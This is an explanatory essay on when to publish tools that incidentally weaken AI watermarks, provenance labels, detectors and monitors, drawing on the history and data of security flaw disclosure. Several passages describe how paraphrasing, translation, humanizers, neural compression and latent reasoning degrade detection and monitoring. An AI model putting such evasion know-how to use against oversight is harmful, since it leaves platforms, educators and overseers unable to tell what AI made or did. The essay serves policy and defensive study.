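# When to publish AI tools that happen to defeat watermarks, detectors and monitors

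## Which AI tools defeat oversight without being built to?

An AI oversight mechanism is any means of telling what an AI system made or is doing. Common kinds are watermarks hidden in AI output, provenance labels attached to files, detectors that estimate whether AI produced a piece of content, and monitors that track an AI system's activity. Other software can weaken each of these, and much of that software has nothing to do with evasion. Translation programs, photo filters and new compression formats all do so to some degree. Incidental defeat is when a tool or finding made for another purpose weakens an oversight mechanism. Its maker then faces an awkward decision about whether to publish it, in what form, and whom to tell first.

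Computer security researchers have argued for decades about when to publish flaws in ordinary software. A similar question became more pressing for AI in August 2026, when the European Union began requiring companies that serve its market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that about 190 organisations signed the accompanying code of practice in July.

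### What the mechanisms do, and what their errors cost

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into AI output so that a matching detector can recognise it later. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would work equally well. For example, "overcast" and "grey" both fit a sentence about cold weather. Normally the model chooses among them using a random number. The method Anthropic adopted, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing the passage. The evidence is weaker for short passages, and for factual statements and computer code, where the model has little freedom in what it writes. A positive result could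 mean that Claude wrote the text or that it heavily edited someone else's, and a negative result does not show that a person wrote it.

Image watermarks are embedded in the picture data. In July 2026 one of them exposed a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell, even after people had taken screenshots of it and passed them between platforms, as The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* recounts. Such a check works only if the company behind the image generator takes part, and it can go wrong even when no other tool interferes. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had classed five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, reported that Google's Gemini chatbot gave contradictory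 answers about a single video file.

A provenance label is a signed note in a file's metadata that records where the file came from. The usual standard, C2PA, is also used by camera makers and photo-editing software. Anyone can read such a label without a key, but it is separate from the image itself, so converting the file's format, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can remove the label, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Social media users depend on the platforms to read the labels for them. A journalist at Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms that had promised to label them, and the results were inconsistent. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news media, identified one cause. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta's generator that Instagram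 recognised, because they were not checking the metadata field where Meta records the information.

A detector is a program that judges whether AI made a piece of content. It may look for a watermark; without one, it relies on statistical traces, such as phrases that AI models often use or faint regularities in pixels. Teachers and universities use detectors that rely on such traces, and a false alarm can mean accusing a particular student. Adelphi University in New York disciplined a student, Orion Newby, for allegedly passing off AI writing as his own. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that a judge reversed the measures and ordered the university to expunge his record. The university had defended its detector in court as reliable and, according to Newsday, said the professor had also weighed the essay's content and other factors.

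A missed case is less visible. A forged photograph circulates as real, and the lack of a warning may even help it spread. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that watermarks and detectors create false confidence in whatever passes as genuine.

The better detectors rarely make mistakes on text that is purely human or purely machine-made. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, ran 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 AI texts through two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and neither made a mistake. Detectors struggle with mixed authorship. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model polish the prose of 642 published research abstracts. Neither detector flagged any untouched abstract from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the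 polished versions, depending on the period, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. These are not quite false alarms, because the model's instructions went beyond correcting grammar, but a university that allows AI polishing and punishes AI authorship cannot tell the two apart from the score. Similarly, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarms were rare when only a plain "AI" verdict counted, and rose by an order of magnitude when "mixed" and less confident verdicts counted as well.

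A monitor is a person or program that watches an AI system's actions, output or written reasoning for signs of trouble. AI developers use monitors, and so do businesses that let AI agents handle files, email or money. If a monitor misses a problem, an agent may leak a password or delete a database, and people may not find out until they see the damage. False alarms halt honest work, and if there are enough of them, the people on duty learn to dismiss warnings without checking them.

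### Intended and incidental defeat

Some tools are built to defeat oversight. Companies sell "humanizers", programs that rework AI text until detectors no longer flag it, and in 2026 developers published watermark removers. When Karr and colleagues tested AI-rewritten abstracts, the two commercial detectors caught between 56 and 87 percent of them before humanization and 4 percent or fewer afterwards. The maker of a humanizer advertises that it evades detectors, so its purpose is clear, and some legal tests depend on purpose.

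An image format has affected detectors nearly as much, though nobody designed it to. JPEG AI, which the JPEG standards committee published in February 2025, uses neural networks to compress pictures. It keeps impressive quality at about a tenth of the data rate of traditional JPEG, according to *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025). But a genuine photograph in this format carries traces much like those of a synthetic one. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) tested nine deepfake detectors on real and synthetic images before and after compression. At the strongest setting, false alarms on real photographs rose for all nine. The rate went from 0 to 97 percent for one detector, from 13 to 99 percent for another, and from 1 to 16 percent for the most robust. Gentler compression helped only some detectors. With about eight times as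 many bits per pixel, one returned to zero false alarms, while another still flagged 97 percent of real photographs. At medium settings, one detector also missed 66 percent of fakes, up from 46 percent before compression.

Neural codecs, which compress audio by regenerating it, are now widely used, and they can severely disrupt watermarks added to finished audio, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026). *Realism to Deception* (2025) found a similar effect in photos and video, where face-editing software meant to remove noise, restore detail or smooth skin misleads deepfake detectors of various designs.

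The tools that weaken text watermarks without being built to are usually those that rewrite or translate. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that mild paraphrasing does little harm to its own text watermark, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. For example, a text written by Claude may lose its watermark in another company's translation program. Translation can also add a watermark to human writing. When Claude translates a letter that a person wrote in Polish into English, the translation is watermarked because Claude chooses every word. Models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of written words create a similar problem for monitors of written reasoning, which are left with little to read.

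Research findings need separate treatment because they don't defeat oversight until someone acts on them. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, showed that edits which preserve meaning can significantly weaken Google's text watermark, and proposed a stronger design. A reader could exploit the weakness without adopting that design. Such tests can also be reassuring. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three variants of a newer watermark, which a model adds by following written instructions. It measured how often a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Repeated paraphrasing lowered this figure from 0.99 or more to between 0.80 and 0.87, and only one variant came near 0.5, at 0.60, under the heaviest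 rewriting. Both people deciding whether to rely on that watermark and people hoping to evade it need these results.

Whether a tool's defeat of oversight counts as intended or incidental depends on why its maker built it, but users have their own purposes. *Deceptive Beauty* (2025), a study of beauty filters and deepfake detectors, accounts for this by applying the same filters to real pictures, as a person who wants to look better would, and to fakes, as a deceiver would.

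### Why the side effect is the hardest to judge

A humanizer would have few uses if detectors did not exist. A compression format or translation program has millions of users who want what it openly offers, and withholding it to protect a detector would penalize all of them for what a few do. People can also have honest reasons to remove a mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could put an AI signature on the result. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) gives a more serious example from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary film-maker records a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation. Her editing software has attached her name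 to the file by default. A program that strips metadata would protect her, but it would also strip an AI label from a forgery.

A developer may not know that their tool weakens a watermark. To find out whether a translation program does, its developer has to run the watermark's detector, which is mostly impossible for text. Anthropic offers its text detector in private preview to bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to selected businesses that must check their own output. Makers of unrelated software don't clearly qualify. Images, video and audio have been easier to check since October 2026, when Google opened its detection website to everyone after more than a year with selected testers. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the website detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao.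 Open access also lets people trying to evade detection check whether they have succeeded.

A vendor can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software, but it is hard to say who would do so for JPEG AI. The standard prescribes the design of the decoder, which turns the compressed file back into a picture, so a phone manufacturer that altered it to suit detectors would no longer comply. That leaves the repair to whoever maintains each detector, and abandoned detectors will go unrepaired. Cannas and colleagues found early signs that training detectors on JPEG AI images reduces the errors, and *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* identifies traces that distinguish a compressed photograph from a synthetic one. The uniform decoder may help, since pictures from different manufacturers should show similar traces. In audio, Wu, Huang and Toda (2026), in *NeuMark*, built a watermark that withstands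 neural codecs much better, but it does not protect recordings already in circulation with an older mark.

### What a maker can take back

A tool can be released as an idea, a paper, working code, a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour), or a hosted service that runs on the maker's own computers. These forms differ in what a person needs in order to misuse them. An idea, such as the remark that a certain kind of compression causes detectors to make mistakes, helps only someone with the skill and money to develop it. A paper adds a method and evidence that it works, which saves a competent reader many failed attempts. Code lets people use the method without understanding it, and releasing the weights means they don't have to pay for training either. A hosted service may require only a browser.

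A hosted service is the easiest form of a tool to use and also the easiest to withdraw. Its operator can refuse customers, limit what they do, change the tool at short notice or switch it off, although whatever users have already made with it remains. The maker of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change, has no control over the copies. Deleting a code repository stops new downloads from it but doesn't remove earlier copies. When a journal retracts a paper, people who have read it still know what it says. Ideas can't be recalled at all, though arguably a maker gains least by withholding them, since other people may well arrive at the same idea independently.

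When to release a tool is a separate choice from what form to release it in, and the terms for timing come mostly from computer security. Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw at once, without waiting for a fix. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix the flaw, then publishing after an agreed or preset delay. Staged release means opening a model or tool in steps, to few users or in weaker versions first. Coordinated disclosure requires somebody to tell. For a text watermark, that is plainly the company that holds the key. For JPEG AI, it would have been the separate teams behind nine detectors and anyone who had built on their work. Staged release requires that the maker can still stop between steps, which is a reason to start with the hosted service and release the weights last.

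## How did security researchers decide when to publish a flaw?

The dispute over publishing flaws is older than computers. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs promoted his employer's lock at London's Great Exhibition by opening the locks of British competitors. He picked a Chubb lock on a vault door in 25 minutes in front of witnesses, and locked it again in seven (Kastner 2006, *National Insecurity*). Another firm, Bramah, had kept a padlock in its shop window since 1801, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it after 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. Bankers sent panicked letters to the newspapers, and the lockmakers first defended their products and then improved them.

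Some people thought Hobbs had done harm. Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, reprinted a magazine's remark that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". Tomlinson (1853) gave the classic answer in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*. He argued that thieves already knew more about picking locks than any book could teach them, so silence kept only honest owners uninformed. He compared the case to recent reports that London milk was adulterated, from which customers learned what the milkmen already knew.

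Tomlinson was guessing at what thieves knew, and the evidence is mixed. The magazine itself noted that the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier. But a lock that occupied an expert for 51 hours was probably beyond most burglars. Chubb promised to improve its future locks, but that didn't help people who already had an old one. A software vendor can also fix the copies it has already sold, so it makes sense to keep a software flaw secret for a while, fix it and then publish. Security researchers have argued mostly about how long the secrecy should last and who should decide.

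### Bugtraq and "information anarchy"

In the early years of computing, people who found a flaw told the vendor quietly. From 1988 they could also tell CERT (now CERT/CC), a coordination centre that the US defence research agency DARPA set up after a worm spread across the early internet. CERT checked each report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was ready. According to the security writer Bruce Schneier in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), vendors had no reason to hurry, since nothing would become public until they acted. He writes that many flaws stayed open for years and that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak about them.

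The Bugtraq mailing list began in November 1993 as a reaction to this. Its members published flaws whether or not the vendor had responded, often with enough detail for others to reproduce the attack. This practice was called full disclosure. Vendors began to hurry because journalists read the list too. By 2001 CERT/CC was giving vendors 45 days before it published a flaw. But its paying subscribers heard about flaws immediately, and Schneier objected that this created a group of insiders.

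Criminals also read Bugtraq. In October 2001 Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of step-by-step attack instructions "information anarchy". In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), he pointed to five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that had caused billions of dollars of damage within a year. Each used a flaw for which someone had already published instructions, and some reused the published file names and code. Publication had also failed to persuade users to protect themselves. Vendors had issued patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them.

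Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor first and, once a patch existed, to publish which products had the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. Only the instructions for carrying out the attack would stay private. He wrote that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also warned that vendors would stop being open about flaws if openness always led to attacks.

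Schneier replied the following month with an idea he called the window of exposure, which can be drawn as a graph of danger over time. The danger rises as more people learn of a flaw, and rises steeply when someone writes an exploit, because unskilled people can then attack. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, but never to zero, because many computers go unpatched. The aim is to keep the area under the curve small. Secrecy may slow the rise, but it also lets the vendor put off the patch, and it fails entirely if an attacker found the flaw first.

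Schneier also defended publishing the details of a flaw. When researchers described a flaw only in outline, vendors dismissed it as theoretical, and without demonstration code nobody could check that a patch worked. He gave the example of Niels Ferguson, who found a weakness in Intel's video encryption system but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel said the system was still secure, so potential customers had to take either Ferguson's word or Intel's. Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier answered that there was a fire, since the flaws existed whether or not anyone published them.

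Both arguments have gaps. The copied code shows that publication saved the worms' writers some work, but not that they would have failed without it. Schneier's point about pressure on vendors hardly applies to those five worms, because the vendors had already issued patches. The remaining dispute in those cases was whether people should circulate working code while most users were still unprotected, and on that the two men were closer than their tone suggests. Schneier thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use exploits, wanted vendors to have a few weeks' notice, and opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody could easily fix. The larger difference was that Culp set no limit on how long a vendor could take.

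Schneier also admitted that tools are hard to sort by purpose. Security people had vilified the author of SATAN, a program that probed networks for weaknesses, yet by 2001 such scanners were ordinary products. L0phtCrack began as a hacker's tool for breaking passwords, and a later version went on sale to administrators looking for weak ones. He wrote of good and bad tools that "sometimes the difference is merely marketing". In doubtful cases he preferred release, even if criminals benefited too.

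### From "responsible" to "coordinated" disclosure

Software companies and some researchers settled on a compromise they called responsible disclosure, in which the researcher warned the vendor privately and published later. In a January 2007 essay, Schneier agreed that this was a good idea but argued that it worked only because full disclosure remained possible. A flaw harms a program's users much more than its vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem. A threat to publish creates that problem almost as well as publication does, if the vendor believes it.

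The term "responsible disclosure" implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible, and Microsoft later asked people to say "coordinated" instead. CERT/CC also defines the two terms differently. In responsible disclosure, the researcher announces a timetable and the vendor adapts to it. In coordinated disclosure, they negotiate a date, sometimes with a third party's help, and publish together, usually without every detail. If they cannot agree, the researcher may still publish everything.

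CERT/CC prefers coordination because users deserve to know about flaws in the products they use, but publishing a flaw before anyone has reviewed or mitigated it exposes them to attack. It also cites earlier research that found neither total secrecy nor instant publication best for society. This argument doesn't settle what to do when a vendor negotiates slowly or in bad faith. Google adopted a stricter rule because of its experience with slow vendors.

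### How a 90-day deadline works

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose when flaws were published. Many fixes took over six months, according to Project Zero (2019), and some never came. The team therefore gave every vendor the same 90 days. Early in 2015 it published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products that the companies had not fixed in time. In one case, the vendor's regular monthly update was due two days after the deadline. After the resulting controversy, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported.

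Under the version of the rule that applied from 2021 until November 2026, the researcher sent the vendor a private report with the technical details and the deadline. The flaw then stayed secret for a period called an embargo. Project Zero kept its own record of the flaw closed to outsiders while the vendor prepared a fix, often with the researcher's help. Once the fix was available, users had 30 days to install it before Project Zero published the details. In the examples in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 becomes public on day 113.

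If a vendor hasn't fixed a flaw by day 90, Project Zero publishes it. A vendor that has promised a fix by day 104 can ask for the grace period, which moves publication to day 120. The 90 days continue to run if the vendor ignores the report, and if it refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes earlier. Project Zero reasons that there is no security reason to hide something the vendor doesn't consider worth fixing. It found that vendors assessed its reports more carefully as a result of this policy.

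When criminals or spies are already using a flaw, the vendor has only seven days, with a possible grace period of three. Google concedes that a week may be too short to produce a patch, but considers it long enough to tell users to switch off a service or restrict access to it. Google also argues that more devices are compromised each day the flaw stays secret.

Project Zero argued that publishing an unfixed flaw put users at little risk. Its reports usually described one part of an attack, and turning that part into a reliable attack took a lot more work. Anyone with the skill to do that could generally find a flaw of their own. Most late fixes also arrived soon after the deadline. Of the 2,131 flaws the team had counted under the deadline by the end of July 2025, it had published 95 without a fix.

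Other researchers found this persuasive. The security firm behind Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, adopted the same 90 and 30 days. Project Zero reported that one vendor had become 40 percent faster at responding over seven years and that another had doubled the frequency of its security updates. But the team also acknowledged that some vendors dealt with its reports at the expense of reports without a deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from changing the order in which vendors fixed flaws. (Researchers have also measured how disclosure affects the number of attacks, with mixed results.)

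### The argument over the extra 30 days

The 30 days for installing a fix were always the least settled part of the policy. Project Zero had long known that attackers quickly take patches apart to see what they repair. Defenders can rarely put in the same effort, so withholding the details after a fix may leave them worse informed than attackers.

In 2020 Project Zero tried a rule without the extra 30 days and published on day 90 regardless of when the fix came. The team hoped that vendors would ship fixes earlier, so that users had longer to install them. Willis (2021), announcing the team's next policy, reported no significant change in how fast vendors worked. Vendors also still worried that details would appear before most users had the patch. In response, the team added the 30 days. Willis called this a slight regression, because the delay would make it harder for defenders to judge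 their risk, test patches and look for similar flaws. He expected to shorten both periods, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they did not change.

The next experiment concerned the start of the embargo. A fix often has to pass through several companies. For example, after a chip maker repairs its driver, phone manufacturers must build the repair into their own updates, but they might not know that a repair is coming. So from July 2025, Project Zero announced the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw. Willis (2025) denied that this would help attackers, since the notice contained no technical details and everybody knows that complex software has flaws.

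### What changed in November 2026

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software, both announced new deadlines. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) set out Project Zero's on 13 November, and *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set out Anthropic's on 16 November.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
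|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days at first, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others |
| Wait between a fix and full details | Formerly 30 days; now no separate wait | Formerly 45 days; now 30 |
| Extra time for a late fix | Formerly up to 14 days; now none | By agreement, where a quick fix is impossible |
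| Vendor does not reply | Deadline keeps running | Outside coordinator after 15 days, formerly 30 |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

Project Zero's first step is less severe than it looks. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, the details now appear on day 90, 13 days later than before. If the fix takes 83 days, they appear 23 days earlier than before. The later steps put more pressure on vendors. From January 2028, the details will be published before any fix that takes longer than a month.

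This is the 2020 rule again, but for a different reason. Silvanovich argues that people can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch so fast that it is reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that an exploit exists as soon as the patch does. If so, waiting thirty days after a fix to publish the details hides very little from attackers and may give users a false sense of safety. Anthropic shortened its own wait after a patch but kept one, and its announcement doesn't explain why. A wait might still hold back attackers who lack a capable model.

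Both organisations also cite rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else. An embargo protects users only while nobody hostile knows about the flaw. Anthropic says the old policies were based on the assumptions that rediscovery was unlikely and that fixes were made at human speed. A flaw found with one model is now increasingly likely to be found with another, and the company reports seeing this happen more often. Silvanovich makes the same argument. Neither announcement gives a rate of rediscovery, so it is difficult to say whether 30 days is the right length for an embargo.

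In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, and his colleagues shared a security patch for discussion, a stage that normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes his website was receiving probes for that kind of flaw, according to the account quoted in Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could discover the exploit from only a rough description of the problem. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, passed on his conclusion that open-source projects must change how they handle security fixes. Willison added that such fast discovery seems incompatible with the projects' embargoes.

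If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, Project Zero's early notices look riskier than they did in July 2025. But Madhavapeddy's agents knew roughly what the flaw was about, whereas a notice gives only the vendor, the product and the dates. That still leaves an enormous amount of code to search in an operating system, though it may leave very little in a small library. Silvanovich does not discuss the notices.

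A simpler rule was also more practical. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Under the old policy, it often exchanged several messages with a vendor over whether a single flaw counted as fixed. The new date doesn't depend on whether the flaw is fixed, so both sides can automate the process. The team will still record whether a fix exists and say so if there isn't one.

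### Can vendors keep up?

Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. Their main worry was that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still learning to work faster. They also warned that engineers might rush to fix a flaw with a short deadline while a more dangerous one waited, and that a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some benefit for now, and offers the gradual timetable in response.

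The vendors' main objection, that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users who have no patch, is stronger than it was in 2019. Project Zero defended the practice on the grounds that turning a report into an attack took a lot of work, but its new policy is based on how little work that now takes. Easier exploitation makes secrecy less reliable, but it also makes publication more dangerous for anyone without a patch. A shorter deadline is better for users only if it leads to faster fixes, or if attackers would have found the flaw in the meantime anyway.

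Fixes have lagged behind reports so far. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Some of the other reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without telling the company. Still, many open-source maintainers are volunteers with limited time to meet a deadline. Anthropic says it will include a suggested patch with its reports where possible and agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It also offers maintainers free scanning and access to its models. The new timelines don't cover flaws that its models find and no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company did not say which deadline applies to those.

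Anthropic has struggled to keep to its own timetable. When the limit was still 90 days, the security company VulnCheck counted ten unpublished findings that had passed it and 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding overdue reports of high- and critical-severity flaws, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The extension may well have helped users, who would otherwise have faced public flaws without a patch. But if Schneier was right that private warnings work only when vendors believe the threat of publication, each missed deadline makes the next one less effective.

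VulnCheck also found the policy's wording contradictory. In one sentence, Anthropic promised to publish details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, and in another it promised to wait 45 days after a patch. Anthropic's current policy keeps the first sentence, with the new numbers. The two sentences are compatible if the first refers to a summary and the second to the full technical account, but a maintainer planning a release would want to know for certain.

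### Should serious flaws become public sooner?

Under Anthropic's policy, the more dangerous flaws become public first, even though they would do the most damage in the wrong hands. This is because the deadline is meant to hurry the repair. A maintainer with twenty reports and two deadlines can also see which reports to deal with first. That partly answers the vendors' worry about fixing flaws in the wrong order.

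Project Zero sets the same deadline for every flaw it reports. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. A vendor may reasonably live with a minor flaw for longer, but that doesn't make the flaw harder to find. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the expected harm from waiting depends on both how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. The disagreement is narrower in practice because Project Zero reports only serious flaws. Anthropic also reports less serious ones, so it has more reason to rank flaws by severity.

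Neither organisation treats its deadline as absolute. Project Zero had extended deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases by July 2025. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that software updates could only partly protect against. Project Zero will continue to allow rare exceptions of this kind. Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. The JPEG AI image format would raise a similar difficulty, since 30 days would be far too short to revise its published standard.

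## What happened after flaws and exploit code were published?

Culp and Schneier had many cases but few measurements when they argued in 2001. Economists and security researchers have since tested their predictions, mostly with data from before 2008 and always on flaws that people found without today's AI models.

### Do vendors fix published flaws sooner?

In 2004, the security researcher Eric Rescorla wrote in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that there was still no good data showing that embarrassment pushed vendors to make safer software, and that some anecdotes suggested it did not.

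In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the site that hosted the Bugtraq list, to study how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. Disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to release a patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, also concludes that disclosure speeds up patches.

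Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-analyses software data, plotted the raw data on how long publicly and privately reported flaws from 2001 to 2003 went without a patch. The curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. Both results could be right if people tended to publish minor flaws and report serious ones privately, because vendors would then fix the private ones first for being serious. Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched severe flaws faster. But nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so the 29-day estimate depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for such differences.

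Some evidence suggests that coordination helped as well as public pressure. Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The researchers suggest that the centre had better contacts with vendors, and that vendors valued its analysis. On public pressure, Telang and Wattal found in 2005 that companies lost market value when a flaw in their software became public, which fits Schneier's view that vendors treat flaws as a public relations problem.

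When a researcher publishes a flaw at once, attackers know about it for as long as the vendor works on a patch. Whether users gain from getting the patch 29 days sooner therefore depends on what attackers do in that time.

### Do attackers strike more often?

Attacks are hard to count because many victims never notice them and others don't report them. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, avoided this problem by using honeypots, which are computers that nobody uses for real work, so any attempt to get in is an attack. They had records of the traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They compared this traffic with published signatures, which are rules for recognising particular attacks, and counted the attempts to exploit 328 flaws they had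 picked at random from a public database.

In their simplest comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day relative to flaws that were still secret. Patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48, while patching a secret flaw, which also makes it public, added 0.25. Attackers took an average of 40 days to make their first attempt on a flaw published without a patch, but 16 days when the patch came with it. The researchers concluded that patches help attackers write exploits, and that attackers expect many users to be slow to install them.

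These figures are uncertain. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks. The 0.74 is an average of eight comparisons, and nearly all of it comes from the first three, where the standard error was about as large as the effect. In the other five, the estimated effect ranged from a fall of 0.31 attacks a day to a rise of 0.15. The estimated effect of a patch also changed direction with the method. In one regression, which compared each flaw with itself over time, attacks on a public flaw rose by 0.17 a day after a patch. When the researchers also allowed for the time since publication and patching, patches reduced attacks sharply. The study counted attempts rather than successful break-ins, and honeypots may attract many crude attacks and few sophisticated ones.

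The same data give some support to Schneier's doubts about secrecy. In 37 of the 153 cases where the honeypots recorded attacks on a given flaw in a given period, the flaw was not published until two to fifteen months later. If the signatures identified the attacks correctly, some attackers knew about these flaws long before users did.

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used far more data for *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They studied alerts from 2006 and 2007 at firms that paid a US company to watch their networks, a total of 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms according to their article in the LSE Business Review. They compared attacks on flaws that someone had published immediately with attacks on flaws that the finder had first reported to vendors or security companies.

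After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and a firm's risk of a first attack on any given day rose. But the total number of attacks stayed about the same, because they also ended sooner. An earlier paper by the two researchers, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, had found a slight fall in the total. The researchers explain that attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so firms had probably put protections in place sooner.

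On Schneier's graph of danger over time, this would move the hump to the left without shrinking it much. Mitra and Ransbotham therefore warn against concluding from their results that limited disclosure is better. They add that weaker or less sophisticated groups may suffer more of the harm. This matters for their sample, because firms that pay for monitoring can probably react to a published flaw faster than a small business with no security staff. Their alerts also record attempted attacks, not damage. Finders who publish at once may also choose different flaws from those who report privately.

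The researchers also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more when people were reporting many flaws at once, a result that has become more relevant since. They suggest that attackers may deliberately focus on busy periods, when security staff have to divide their attention.

### Does working code do more harm than a description?

Most of these studies treat publication as a single event, although a two-line warning and a finished exploit help attackers to very different degrees. The honeypot study includes a simple economic model that separates them. In the model, an attacker goes ahead if

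C₀ < κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c)

Here C₀ is the cost of writing or obtaining an exploit, κ is the number of attacks the attacker can launch, and c is the cost of each attack. The share of computers that have the flaw is n, the share of those that users have patched is θ, and ρ is the value of a successful attack. The right-hand side is the attacker's expected profit before paying for the exploit.

A description mainly increases the number of attackers who know about the flaw. Each of them still faces C₀, which is low for a skilled programmer and too high for most others. Working code brings C₀ close to zero for everyone. A patch raises θ as users install it, which makes attacks less profitable, but it can also lower C₀ by showing attackers where the flaw was, so the model alone cannot predict whether attacks will rise or fall after a patch.

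The available evidence supports the model's prediction about code. Rescorla cites a study by Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, who found relatively few intrusions while only a description was available and a dramatic increase once tools appeared. In the formula they fitted to incident reports, total incidents grow with the square root of time, so a flaw causes as many incidents in its first month as in the next three. However, Arora and colleagues point out that the sample was very small. Their wider criticism of incident reports also applies, because users had to notice an attack and then choose to report it.

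The honeypot study found no clear effect of exploit availability, but it cannot settle the matter. The researchers counted written explanations of how to attack as exploits, along with code, and the estimate in their main analysis depended on a single flaw.

Researchers have done less to measure what defenders gain from public attack code. The two studies of attackers add one example to those Schneier gave. Both relied on systems that recognise known attacks by their signatures, and the honeypot researchers took theirs from free public collections. Writing a signature requires detailed knowledge of the attack. But the signature doesn't have to include a program that carries out the attack, and its author could receive the details privately.

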